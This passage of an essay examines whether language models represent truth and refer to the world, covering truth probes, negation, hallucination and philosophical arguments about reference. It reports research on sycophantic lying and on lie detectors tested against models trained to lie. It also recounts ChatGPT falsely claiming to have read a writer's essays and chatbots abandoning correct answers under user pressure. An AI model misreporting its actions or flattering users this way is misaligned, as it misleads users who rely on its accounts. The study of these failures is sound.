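The probabilities still carry a lot of information about the world. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) used phrases such as "chilling a drink using", followed by "ice", "snow", "fire" or "yesterday". Chilling a drink with fire is impossible, while chilling one with "yesterday" is inconceivable, close to what philosophers call a category mistake. People rated both kinds of event as about equally unlikely, with ratings close to zero. Language models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families gave the two kinds clearly different probabilities, though they were trained only to predict text. This makes sense because people write mostly about things that can happen and sometimes about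 magic, but hardly ever about chilling a drink with a day of the week. But nothing in the ten-per-cent myth is impossible or inconceivable, so this kind of information wouldn't show that the myth is false.

### Why a predictor might track truth anyway

Shanahan's critics think he inferred too much from what training rewards. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that evolution selected people for leaving descendants rather than for believing truths, yet people track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them leave descendants. Similarly, a network trained only to predict text might track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

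Separating true statements from false ones may help a model predict text because its training text has many authors, some more reliable than others. A writer who has just claimed that the Moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a network that can recognise the first claim as false can better predict the next one. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis: true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

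They worked out how much there is to gain in a simple artificial case. Each training text makes two statements, such as one about a capital city and one about a politician's nationality. With probability $\rho$ both are true, and otherwise both answers are random. A network that ignores whether the first statement was true can only give the correct second answer a probability of about $\rho$ every time. A network that checks the first statement can be confident of the second after a truth and spread its bets after a falsehood. If there are very many possible answers, the check lowers the average penalty by

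$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. This comes to a whole bit if half the texts are false, and about 0.08 bits if one in a hundred is.

Ravfogel and colleagues found that a tiny network trained on such texts learned to separate true statements from false ones even when 99 per cent of the texts were true. It memorised the true answers within the first 1,000 batches of training, but its internal states began to show the separation only after about 7,500. At roughly the same time, it began to give the correct answer a lower probability after a false statement. When all the training texts were true, the separation never appeared.

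The researchers could also say how a network of this sort does it. In simplified form, the subject of a statement adds the stored answer $u_{g(x)}$ to the network's internal state, and the answer actually printed subtracts itself:

$$\beta\,u_{g(x)} - \beta\,u_{y}$$

If the printed answer $y$ matches the stored one, the two terms cancel. Otherwise they leave a remainder. The network then rescales its internal state to a standard size. When the terms have cancelled, this amplifies the rest of the state and makes the next prediction more confident. Comparing the printed answer with the stored one in this way doesn't require the network to understand the statement.

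The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 showed some of the same behaviour. When asked what language someone speaks, it assigned the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues don't claim that Llama uses the same mechanism as their tiny network.

Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary writing is weaker than the rest. It comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled the events. About two per cent of the events were labelled "certainly false", and two events in the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. But the label seems to cover events that the article itself says did not happen, such as a strike that the union called off, so an article with several such events may be entirely true.

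A more basic difficulty is that "true" in their artificial world means the answer that training text usually gives. If most writers repeat the ten-per-cent myth, a network that compares statements with the most common answer will count the myth as true and the correction as false. Real text can help, because a network also has to predict encyclopedias and neurology textbooks, whose writers deny the myth. To predict all of this text well, it has to represent what careful writers say as well as what most people say. But it would still be representing a fact about writers. Careful writers are right about Burundi's location, but where they are all mistaken, both the network and Bob will be too.

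### The trouble with "not"

Adding "not" to a true statement makes it false but hardly changes which words belong together, so negation is a good test of whether a model tracks truth or association. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) had several early models, including two sizes of BERT, fill in the missing word in statements and their negations. BERT completed both "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ..." with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability in the negated sentence. For most kinds of fact, the models ranked the possible answers to a statement and to its negation in nearly the same order.

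A single stray word could also mislead the models. Given "Talk? Birds can ...", BERT filled in "talk". When the researchers put a tempting wrong answer in front of questions BERT had answered correctly, its accuracy usually fell by more than 60 percentage points. They concluded that the models were matching patterns more than recalling facts.

They then trained a BERT network from scratch to fill gaps in artificial sentences about 200 invented subjects. Half the sentences contained "not", and the network could have learned from the examples that if something was good, it was not bad. It got about 90 per cent right on the sentences it had trained on and about 20 per cent on new ones. When they trained it further to label sentences as true or false, it labelled all the new ones correctly. So a network of this design could learn how "not" affects truth, but it hadn't learned this from filling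 gaps.

If Shanahan's claim is read as an empirical one, this is the kind of result we would expect. But the models were small ones from 2018 and 2019, and the test looked mainly at their output. A model that outputs "fly" after "Birds cannot" may be following a common pattern of wording, even if another part of the network encodes that the sentence is false.

### What a probe is

To look for such a signal, researchers use a probe, like the one that Allen-Zhu and Li used to find out when a network could identify someone's employer. A truth probe works as follows:

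1. The researchers feed a model many sentences whose truth they already know.
2. For each sentence, they record the string of numbers that one layer of the network has computed by the end of the sentence. They use the end because a typical language model processes text from left to right, so nothing computed at the first word depends on the last.
3. They look for a formula that separates the numbers for true sentences from the numbers for false ones. The model itself doesn't change.
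4. They test the formula on sentences about other subjects.

The formula can be very simple. Take the average of the strings for true sentences, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and subtract the average for false ones, $\mu_{\text{false}}$. The result is a direction, $\theta$, and the score of a new sentence with numbers $x$ shows how far it lies in that direction:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score} = \theta \cdot x$$

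If the average of all the strings is first subtracted from each one, the probe classifies a string with a positive score as "true". The probe never receives the sentence itself, so all its correct classifications depend on information the network has computed.

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained more complicated probes on sentences about five topics and tested them on a sixth, with fairly good results. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the work with a larger model, LLaMA 30b. Their probes classified 81 to 83 per cent of statements about scientific facts correctly. When they inserted "not" into the statements, accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than chance. Even probes trained on both the original statements and hundreds of negated statements about companies reached only 53 to 60 per cent.

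A probe that does worse than chance is detecting something other than truth, possibly whether the things in a sentence go together. "Earth", "orbits" and "Sun" go together whether the sentence says that the Earth does or doesn't orbit the Sun. If the probe is trained only on positive statements, nothing in its training data distinguishes this property from truth.

### Truth against probability

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, designed their study around this problem. They wrote several kinds of simple statements that hardly anyone would dispute. For each kind, they measured the correlation between whether a statement was true and the probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model gave to its text. A correlation of 1 means that truth and probability rise together perfectly, and a negative correlation means that true statements tend to be less probable than false ones.

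| Kind of statement | Correlation between truth and probability |
|---|---|
| A city is in a certain country | 0.85 |
| A city is *not* in a certain country | −0.63 |
| A Spanish word means a certain English word | 0.95 |
| A Spanish word does *not* mean a certain English word | −0.89 |

The negative figures arise because a likely completion can make a negated statement false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country. A probe that detected only probable text would therefore do well on the first and third rows and very badly on the other two.

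Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to tell likely text from unlikely text, using passages that stated no facts and ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. It was good at telling true statements about Spanish words from false ones, but it did worse than chance on some of the negated statements. Probes trained on true and false statements did much better across the different kinds of statement, especially when the training data included statements and their opposites. In the two bigger models, probes trained only on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers correctly classified more than 95 per cent of the statements about Spanish words.

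This is good evidence against the empirical version of Shanahan's claim. The size of a number and the meaning of "fruta" have little in common except that statements about either can be true or false. The probes in LLaMA-2 found something other than the probability of the text.

The signal also varies by layer. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, statements about cities and their negations separated in opposite directions, as they would if those layers represented only that "Beijing" and "China" go together. In later layers the directions lined up. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports the same development in more detail, using AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on plain factual statements were almost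 perfect on such statements from the fourth layer onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always scored the false statement higher. This problem went away in the middle layers. The choice of layer can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's failure, though, because they used layers near the end of a 60-layer network.

Marks and Tegmark separate "true" from "likely to be the next words" in their experiments. But they admit that they can't separate "true" from "commonly believed", because they used only uncontroversial statements. This matters for the ten-per-cent myth, which is a problem because many people believe it. A fairer test would use statements that most people get wrong and a careful reference work gets right.

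### One signal or several

If a network had a single internal marker for truth, a probe that found it in one setting should work in every other. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested this on the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but they failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, well below the score expected from guessing.

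Training one probe on all the kinds together did work, so at least one direction separates true from false in every setting tested. But a probe trained in only one setting will probably find a narrower signal. The paper also found that ordinary truths and sycophantic lies had more in common in base models than in chatbots. Post-training, which usually makes models more truthful on questions like those in *TruthfulQA*, seems to have moved sycophancy away from other falsehoods inside the network.

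There are two possible explanations for this. The network may have several signals, each correlated with truth in some situations, and a probe trained on all of those situations may combine them. Or the network may represent a falsehood that a chatbot produces to please someone differently from a false sentence about a city, as flattery differs from error in people. The results so far don't show which explanation is right.

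Deliberate lying is generally the harder case. *Did you lie* evaluated lie detectors on models that researchers had either asked or trained to lie. Among models asked to lie, detectors worked better on the more capable ones, but every detector that relied on internal states or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to lie. Testing a lie detector requires a model that "believes" the opposite of what it prints, and the study found that most of the models others had built for this purpose didn't clearly do so.

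Sometimes asking the model works well. Anthropic reported in 2025 that asking a model to classify its own statements as truthful or not gave an average AUROC of 0.82, even though the statements included lies its trainers had taught it to tell. Further training for honesty raised this to 0.88. If a model can often identify its own false statements when asked, it must compute something related to their falsehood, whether or not anyone has found a single direction that represents it.

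### Carrying information and using it

A truth probe shows that someone who already has the right labels can extract information about truth from a network's internal states. It doesn't show that the network uses that information. Similarly, a botanist can read how much rain fell in 1890 from the rings of an old oak, but the tree doesn't use this information. On the usual philosophical account, a state that nothing uses doesn't represent anything.

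To find out whether a network uses a signal, researchers have to change it and see what happens. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 two statements about Spanish words, each followed by the label TRUE or FALSE, and then a third statement for it to label. While the network processed the third, they pushed its internal states along the direction a probe had found. On their scale, 0 meant no effect and 1 meant that the model labelled a false statement as true as confidently as it would a true one, or the other way round.

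The 13-billion-parameter model gave these results for probes trained on statements about cities and their negations:

| How the researchers found the direction | False made to look true | True made to look false |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression, a standard statistical method | 0.33 | 0.52 |

The two probes classified the statements about Spanish words about equally well, but the direction one found strongly affected the model's labels, while the other's had much less effect. We therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether a probe has found what the network uses.

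These results call for caution because pushing along the direction for merely probable text, found by the same averaging method, also had a large effect, with scores of 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark suspect that this is because truth and probability are so closely correlated for Spanish words. The experiment also tested only how the signal affects the model's labeling of sentences, so it doesn't show that the signal affects what the model writes about Burundi.

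Ravfogel and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary writing. They gave Llama 3 several false sentences, which made it less likely to correctly complete a statement about which language somebody spoke. When they shifted the model's internal states in the direction of truth, the probability of the right answer tended to go up again. In that situation, the direction that separates true from false seems to influence which word comes next.

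Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief:

- **Accuracy:** the state generally distinguishes true statements from false ones, at least on subjects where the model ought to do well.
- **Coherence:** what the state indicates about one statement fits what it indicates about logically related ones. If it marks a statement as true, it should mark the negation as false.
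- **Uniformity:** the same kind of state does this job across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state in working out what to print.

A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that no language model may have states that meet them well enough, and that many theories of belief don't require anything like an internal label for truth. They look inside models for a practical reason. People reveal their beliefs through their choices, such as which bets to accept, but a language model has no money and only produces text. Researchers can, however, record and alter every number in its network, and they can't do the same with Bob's brain.

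By these standards, the early probes failed at coherence, since they often counted a statement and its negation as both true or both false. The signal in LLaMA-2 does much better, and some evidence suggests that the model uses it. The 2026 results leave most doubt about uniformity. Overall, on simple matters and in fairly large models, the signal resembles a belief more than an association between words, but this is less clear when something pushes a model to print a false statement.

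None of this would persuade Shanahan if he meant the conceptual claim, because a network can meet all four standards without checking or revising anything. But the standards show how much we can learn without settling that dispute, and they make it hard to argue that nothing inside a network could respond to truth.

A probe's failure doesn't show that a model's internal states lack information about what is true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes that failed although a simple formula could still recover the truth from those states. The problem was the examples used to train the probes. If a probe learns from contexts in which the model always gives the answer its instructions call for, it can't distinguish "this is true" from "this is what I am supposed to answer". When the two later differ, the probe may follow the wrong one. A sceptic who cites a failed truth probe has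 to rule out this problem first, as an enthusiast has to rule out mere association when a probe succeeds.

### Answers a model has but doesn't give

If a network computes something about truth and then prints a likely word, the two should sometimes disagree. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman and colleagues tested this by collecting right and wrong answers to factual questions and measuring how often a right answer ranked above a wrong one for the same question. They compared rankings based on the probabilities a model gave to the words with rankings from a probe applied to its internal states. Across three open models, the internal ranking was better by 40 per cent on average. In some cases the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model had failed to produce it in a thousand attempts.

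The probe had learned from labelled examples, so some of its advantage may come from the labels and not from the network. Such cases are still hard to explain if the network contains nothing beyond what its output shows. They are a little like the case of Radford's Albert, who thinks he is only guessing the date of Queen Elizabeth's death, except that Albert does give the answer.

A network can also have a signal for whether it has anything to recall. Lindsey and colleagues found parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku that are active by default and lead to an answer along the lines of "I don't know". A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates other parts that suppress these, and the model answers the question. An invented name, Michael Batkin, doesn't activate them, and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the parts for familiar names, the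 model claimed that Batkin was a chess player.

This signal can go wrong because it tracks familiarity rather than truth. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model produced the title of a famous one that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model lacked the particular fact. People also sometimes confidently give the wrong title for a book by an author they have read.

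*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) explains why even a good predictor should be expected to make such mistakes. Some facts follow no pattern. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, for example, so a network has little chance of reliably learning a date that the training text mentions only once. The paper shows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has learned to predict that text well should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A network could be very good at separating true from false wherever there was something to learn and still make these errors.

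They also blame the way that developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only ten per cent sure still gains by guessing. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model how confident it must be, and penalising wrong answers to match. If the required confidence is $t$, a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, so guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above $t$. With $t$ at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model that is 80 per cent sure would lose a point on average by answering:

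$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$$

Under the usual grading, it would gain 0.8 points by giving the same answer. Chatbots may therefore state some falsehoods because their training rewarded guessing, not because the network has no internal difference between a well-grounded answer and one that merely sounds right.

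## Can words learned from text be about the world?

Knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda means knowing something about a country. A network might store a link that survives rewording and translation, and even mark it as true, but the link might still only connect tokens to other tokens. Whether a language model knows this fact therefore depends partly on whether the word "Burundi", when the model produces it, is about Burundi. Philosophers call this relation between a word and a thing reference. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols inside a machine could come to refer to things.

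### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument against language models on this question is a story that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It can't see the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns, and eventually it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts sending the replies itself.

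The octopus handles small talk well. When the islander describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, it replies with the kind of praise her friend would have sent. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't give her useful advice.

The story has held up poorly as a prediction that learning from text will fail in an emergency. Current chatbots, which have learned from far more text than two castaways could write, usually give sensible advice about bears. But better advice wouldn't refute Bender and Koller's other claim, which is about meaning. They define meaning as the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, and the octopus has had no contact with the things the islanders intend to talk about. If someone showed it a coconut and a rock, it couldn't tell which was the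 coconut.

Shanahan similarly objects that a bare model has no external reality against which to measure its words. But he takes no stand on whether those words have meaning, and in a footnote he allows that a model's symbols are connected to things "indirectly and parasitically", through the people who wrote the training text.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, build a formal theory around this borrowed connection. In their theory, people can learn facts through experience or by reading what others have written, while a language model has only the writing. They conclude that models get around the grounding problem without solving it. They call an output sound if a well-informed person could have drawn the same propositions from reliable sources. A sound output can still be false, because reliable sources can share a mistake.

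Bob's word "Burundi", like the model's, is connected to the country only through other people's use of the word. If that is enough for Bob's word to be about Burundi, a sceptic has to explain why it isn't enough for the model's.

### Names that pass from speaker to speaker

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that borrowing may be enough for both. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which falsely credits him with proving in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved it. When Luke texts a friend that Peano did, his claim is false, but it is still about Peano.

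This would be hard to explain if a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs. Luke's only substantial belief fits Gödel, so on that view his text would be a true statement about Gödel. Saul Kripke proposed that the name refers to Peano because people first used it for him and others picked it up from them, in a chain that eventually reached Luke. Such views are called externalist because they make reference depend on things outside the speaker's head.

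Hilary Putnam added that people often rely on experts to fix what their words refer to. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she is wrong, so her word "beech" must already refer to beeches. This is a problem for the octopus story, because if people can talk about beeches without being able to pick one out, the octopus's inability to pick out a coconut doesn't by itself show that it can't talk about coconuts.

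Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to the objection that a model receives only strings of symbols. Suppose some ants crawl by chance into a pattern that looks like the sentence about Peano. The pattern isn't about anyone, because nothing connects it to Peano. A model's training text looks the same, but it is connected to Peano by a history of people using "Peano" to refer to him, whether or not the model has access to that history.

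They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably accept that Izzy can refer to Peano, although he is about as cut off from the world as a text-only model. A sceptic can agree but reply that Izzy, unlike the model, has a human brain and a strong desire to leave.

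The example makes isolation look less important, but it doesn't show that a model is like Izzy in the ways that matter. Mandelkern and Linzen say the central question is whether a model belongs to a community of speakers as Luke does, and they don't claim to have settled it.

Luke's case also shows that being able to refer to something doesn't guarantee knowledge about it. Luke can talk about Peano even though the only thing he thinks he knows about Peano is false. Similarly, a system that can refer to Burundi meets one condition for knowing where Burundi is, but it may not meet any of the others.

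### Intentions, and a different view of meaning

Kripke's chain may exclude language models, because he thought that each person who picks up a name must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark lacks this intention, so the old reference doesn't carry over.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention can be just an implicit tendency to follow the community's use, since small children use names successfully without ever thinking about reference or linguistic communities. They leave open whether a network could have such a tendency.

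*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts externalism but argues that reference requires intentions. A person can intend to refer to something while knowing nothing about its nature, so Luke's ignorance gives no reason to think that his intentions don't matter. This is a good point, because even if a speaker can refer to Peano without knowing about him, it doesn't follow that something with no intentions at all could do so.

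Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, answer Mandelkern and Linzen from the opposite tradition, internalism. Internalists such as Noam Chomsky explain meaning by what is in the speaker's head. They tend to think that people use words to refer to things, rather than words referring by themselves. For example, Burundi is hilly, joined the United Nations in 1962 and may lose a football match. Internalism is attractive here because it is hard to find one object outside the mind that fits all three descriptions.

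If the internalists are right, the history of the word "Burundi" can't give a model's output its meaning. But internalism also makes contact with the country matter less, so it doesn't simply favour the sceptic. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, for example, hold that meaning comes from how concepts relate to one another. A network could have concepts related in the right way without sensory input, and experiments like those on Dallas and Austin would then be evidence about meaning. Anyone who uses the octopus argument against language models has to explain why contact matters, which isn't easy in either tradition.

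### Libraries and librarians

A library has books about Burundi, but we wouldn't say the library knows where Burundi is. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people know without knowing anything themselves. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask whether this comparison can account for what models write.

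The meaning of copied text is easy to explain. If a page about Shakespeare falls into a photocopier that starts by accident, the copies are still about Shakespeare because the original was. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning. But models also write sentences that nobody has written before, and the meaning of those is harder to explain.

Lederman and Mahowald begin with a simple program that replaces the name in a sentence with another name. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but meaningful. The name comes from one text and the rest from another, and the program reliably preserves the grammar that joins them. But they think that if a program drew words at random and happened to produce the sentence about Shakespeare, the result would only look like a sentence.

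Grammar isn't quite enough to make a sentence intelligible, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but nonsense. One suggestion is that the intelligibility of a language model's output comes from its training text. Models nearly always produce intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. So an unusual kind of library could produce a new sentence about Burundi without having any beliefs.

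Newly coined names are harder for this view to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It invented "Marion Starlight" and said this person played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the reaction that ended the Terror. This sounds like Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him "Marion Starlight", so the model can't have copied the connection between the name and the man from anyone.

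Perhaps the name borrows its reference from some other person's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider several candidates:

- **The raters in post-training.** They expect that models without post-training could do the task too.
- **The designers.** One team might build a network to chat and another might build the same network to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first network's names referred to anything.
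- **The user.** A program that generated prompts at random might happen to produce this one, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader.** They find this the most promising candidate, but a reader can also make sense of marks that the wind has left in sand.

The case is simpler to explain if the model is like a librarian and intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. For anyone who takes a view like Dennett's seriously, the case is therefore some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald claim only this. They offer one example, and they only predict success on a stricter task, in which a model draws a new picture with keyboard characters and names its parts.

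The example is somewhat ambiguous because Marion Starlight also wrote a famous pamphlet for the Third Estate, which sounds more like the Abbé Sieyès, who lived to be 88. If the model, when asked further questions, consistently answered that Starlight was born in Arras and trained as a lawyer, it would be treating the name as Robespierre's rather than just adding plausible details about a revolutionary.

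### What a sentence says and what its producer knows

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think the coined name can refer to someone without the speaker intending it to. Suppose a friend plays the same game with the politician Paul Barras in mind but muddles the history and describes Robespierre. They hold that her text is about Robespierre, whatever she intended. But one could just as well say that she was talking about Barras and got him wrong, as Luke got Peano wrong.

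Stone and Stojnić's argument about ordinary words is stronger. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "rats" by mistake. She didn't intend to use that word, but she has still said something false about rats, and she would lose the point in a quiz. Stone and Stojnić conclude that a word has its usual meaning if it came from the speaker's mental vocabulary and traces back through other speakers to the word's origin. They think a language model also learns words from earlier uses and selects among them, so its words have their usual meanings too.

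A sceptic could answer that slips of the tongue have meaning only because speakers mostly say what they intend. A slip shows that a word can have meaning without being intended, but it doesn't show that something without any intentions could speak English. The photocopier is better evidence, because it has no intentions and its copies are plainly about Shakespeare. Somebody did intend to write the original, but people also wrote the text that models learn from.

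Stone and Stojnić point out that critics of chatbots have to assume that the output means something. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she sent ChatGPT links to her essays. It praised them, and when she asked whether it was actually reading them, it said it was reading "every word". It had not retrieved the essays, and it attributed lines to her that she never wrote. Anyone who calls that reply false is treating it as a claim about the essays.

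They also say that this is "a low bar", since a crude program that retrieved passages and stitched together paraphrases of them would also produce meaningful sentences. They set aside whether the chatbot means what it prints. Whether a sentence is about Burundi is a separate question from whether its producer knows anything about Burundi, as the table shows for "The country to the south of Rwanda is Burundi".

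| Source of the words | Is the sentence about Burundi? | Does the source know it is true? |
|---|---|---|
| Ants in the sand | No | No |
| A photocopier copying an atlas | Yes | No |
| Someone who believes it's Tanzania but says "Burundi" by a slip | Yes | No |
| Bob | Yes | Yes |
| A language model | Probably | Disputed |

Most of the arguments about chains of use concern the middle column. They make it hard to claim that a model's output is just noise that readers mistake for language. They don't show that the model has beliefs, and Stoljar and Zhang could accept all these arguments and still hold that any beliefs it has are about tokens.

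Answering Stoljar and Zhang requires looking at the network's internal states as well as its words. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière think that predicting text, like post-training, might sometimes give those states the function of carrying information about the world. They add that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for this, so a text-only model could have a state about Burundi and a robot standing there might not. A camera gives a network more numbers to find patterns in, and a robot arm controlled by another part of the system doesn't change what the network's states are about.

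### Evidence from the world

Shanahan's condition for belief, the ability to update appropriately on evidence from the world, is separate from the question of whether words are about the world. An atlas can't update on evidence, but it can still contain sentences about Burundi.

Cappelen and Dever reject the objection that ChatGPT doesn't share our world. They divide it into the charge that ChatGPT has no causal connection to the world and the charge that it can't update its beliefs on evidence. Their answer to the first is broadly externalist. As Stone and Stojnić describe it, a system can be connected to things outside it in many ways, including through its design, its training data and the error signals that shape it. On this view, ChatGPT's use of "Burundi" is causally connected to Burundi through the people who wrote about the country. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a system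 needs eyes or hands to be connected to the world.

Their account of evidence might explain how a language model could have grounds for a belief, but it doesn't explain how the model could revise one. On this account, ChatGPT's trained disposition to say something is also its evidence for believing it. Training fixed that disposition, so it can't respond to anything that happened afterwards. If Burundi moved a border post last week, the disposition wouldn't change.

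Cappelen and Dever can also defend their view with their warning against inferring that a system lacks a mind because it performs badly. They point out that children say things without evidence and refuse to defend them, yet nobody doubts that children have beliefs. This defence helps if ChatGPT updates badly, but Shanahan's condition is about whether a system can update at all, and children can.

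A simple chatbot gets some information about the world from its users. If Alice writes that the border post has moved, the chatbot can take this into account for the rest of the conversation. But it must also respond to such information appropriately, and according to research that Stone and Stojnić cite, many chatbots frequently give up a correct answer when a user challenges it. If a chatbot agrees that Burundi is south of Rwanda, then agrees that it is north because someone objects, it has changed its answer without responding to evidence about Burundi.

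### Checking a map

Many systems of 2025 and 2026 can search the web, run programs and process images. Suppose Alice asks one of them which is further south, Bujumbura, the largest city in Burundi, or Gitega, the capital. An imaginary but realistic exchange might go like this:

1. The network's first draft says that Bujumbura is further south.
2. The network then produces a request for a map. The surrounding software recognises the request, fetches the map and converts the image into numbers that the network can process.
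3. The two cities are almost level on the map, so the network produces a request for their coordinates and a short program to compare them.
4. The software runs the program. Bujumbura is at about 3.38 degrees south and Gitega at about 3.43, a difference of between five and six kilometres.
5. The software adds this result to the text, and the network continues with a corrected answer, that Gitega is slightly further south.

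This meets a good part of Shanahan's condition. The answer changed because of something outside both the network and its training text, and if the coordinates had been reversed, the system would presumably have kept its first answer. It also had an external standard to check its words against. It hardly matters that this standard was a map rather than the land itself, because Bob would have used a map too.

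A single correction can't show whether the system updates appropriately, so Alice would have to give it bad evidence as well. She could supply a map with the two names swapped, or insist that the first answer was right. If the system accepted the doctored map without comparing it with another source, it would be following its latest input regardless of its source. It would be much closer to what Bob does if it noticed the conflict, looked for a better map and kept the correct answer.

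Alice also needs to know that the system checked the map. ChatGPT gave Guinzburg a confident account of reading essays it had never retrieved, and a system could also print "I checked the map" without requesting one. The record of what the software fetched is better evidence than the system's description of what it did.

A program that fetches coordinates still lacks other parts of Shanahan's picture. It doesn't live among other speakers in a shared world, as Alice does, and fetching coordinates doesn't show communicative intent. Stone and Stojnić argue that retrieved text and extra processing may constrain what a chatbot writes, but don't make it better at recognising what the user needs to know. These gaps matter less for knowledge than for conversation, because Bob could know which city is further south without ever telling anyone.

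The correction may also be lost when Alice starts a new conversation, so the system may draft the same wrong answer again. Some systems save notes and put them back into the text later, a little like a forgetful man relying on a notebook. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that such a man's notes can count as beliefs if he consults the notebook readily and trusts it. Many philosophers disagree, but those who accept the argument can hardly rule out a chatbot's notes as beliefs merely because they are outside the network.

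Nothing in the exchange changed the bare model. Let $\theta$ stand for its parameters, $q$ for Alice's question and $m$ for the text and image that the software added. With invented numbers, the probability that the next word of the answer is "Gitega" might be

$$P_\theta(\text{Gitega} \mid q) = 0.30, \qquad P_\theta(\text{Gitega} \mid q, m) = 0.97$$

The parameters are the same in both cases, and only the text and image to the right of the bar differ. Shanahan can therefore still say that the model inside is a sequence predictor with no more access to the world than before, and that only the system as a whole checked anything. But the system could use the coordinates only because the network responded to them correctly, so the update is partly due to the network.

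The networks inside such systems also differ from the one Shanahan described in 2022. Developers now train many of them on images as well as text, and reward them for completing tasks with tools, such as writing a program that gives the right result. The parameters of a network trained this way depend partly on what happened when tools carried out its requests, not only on what people wrote. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, this history could allow the network's internal states to be about the world, provided the training favoured those states because the information they carried led to success. The network would keep those states even if it lost access to the tools and only predicted the next word.
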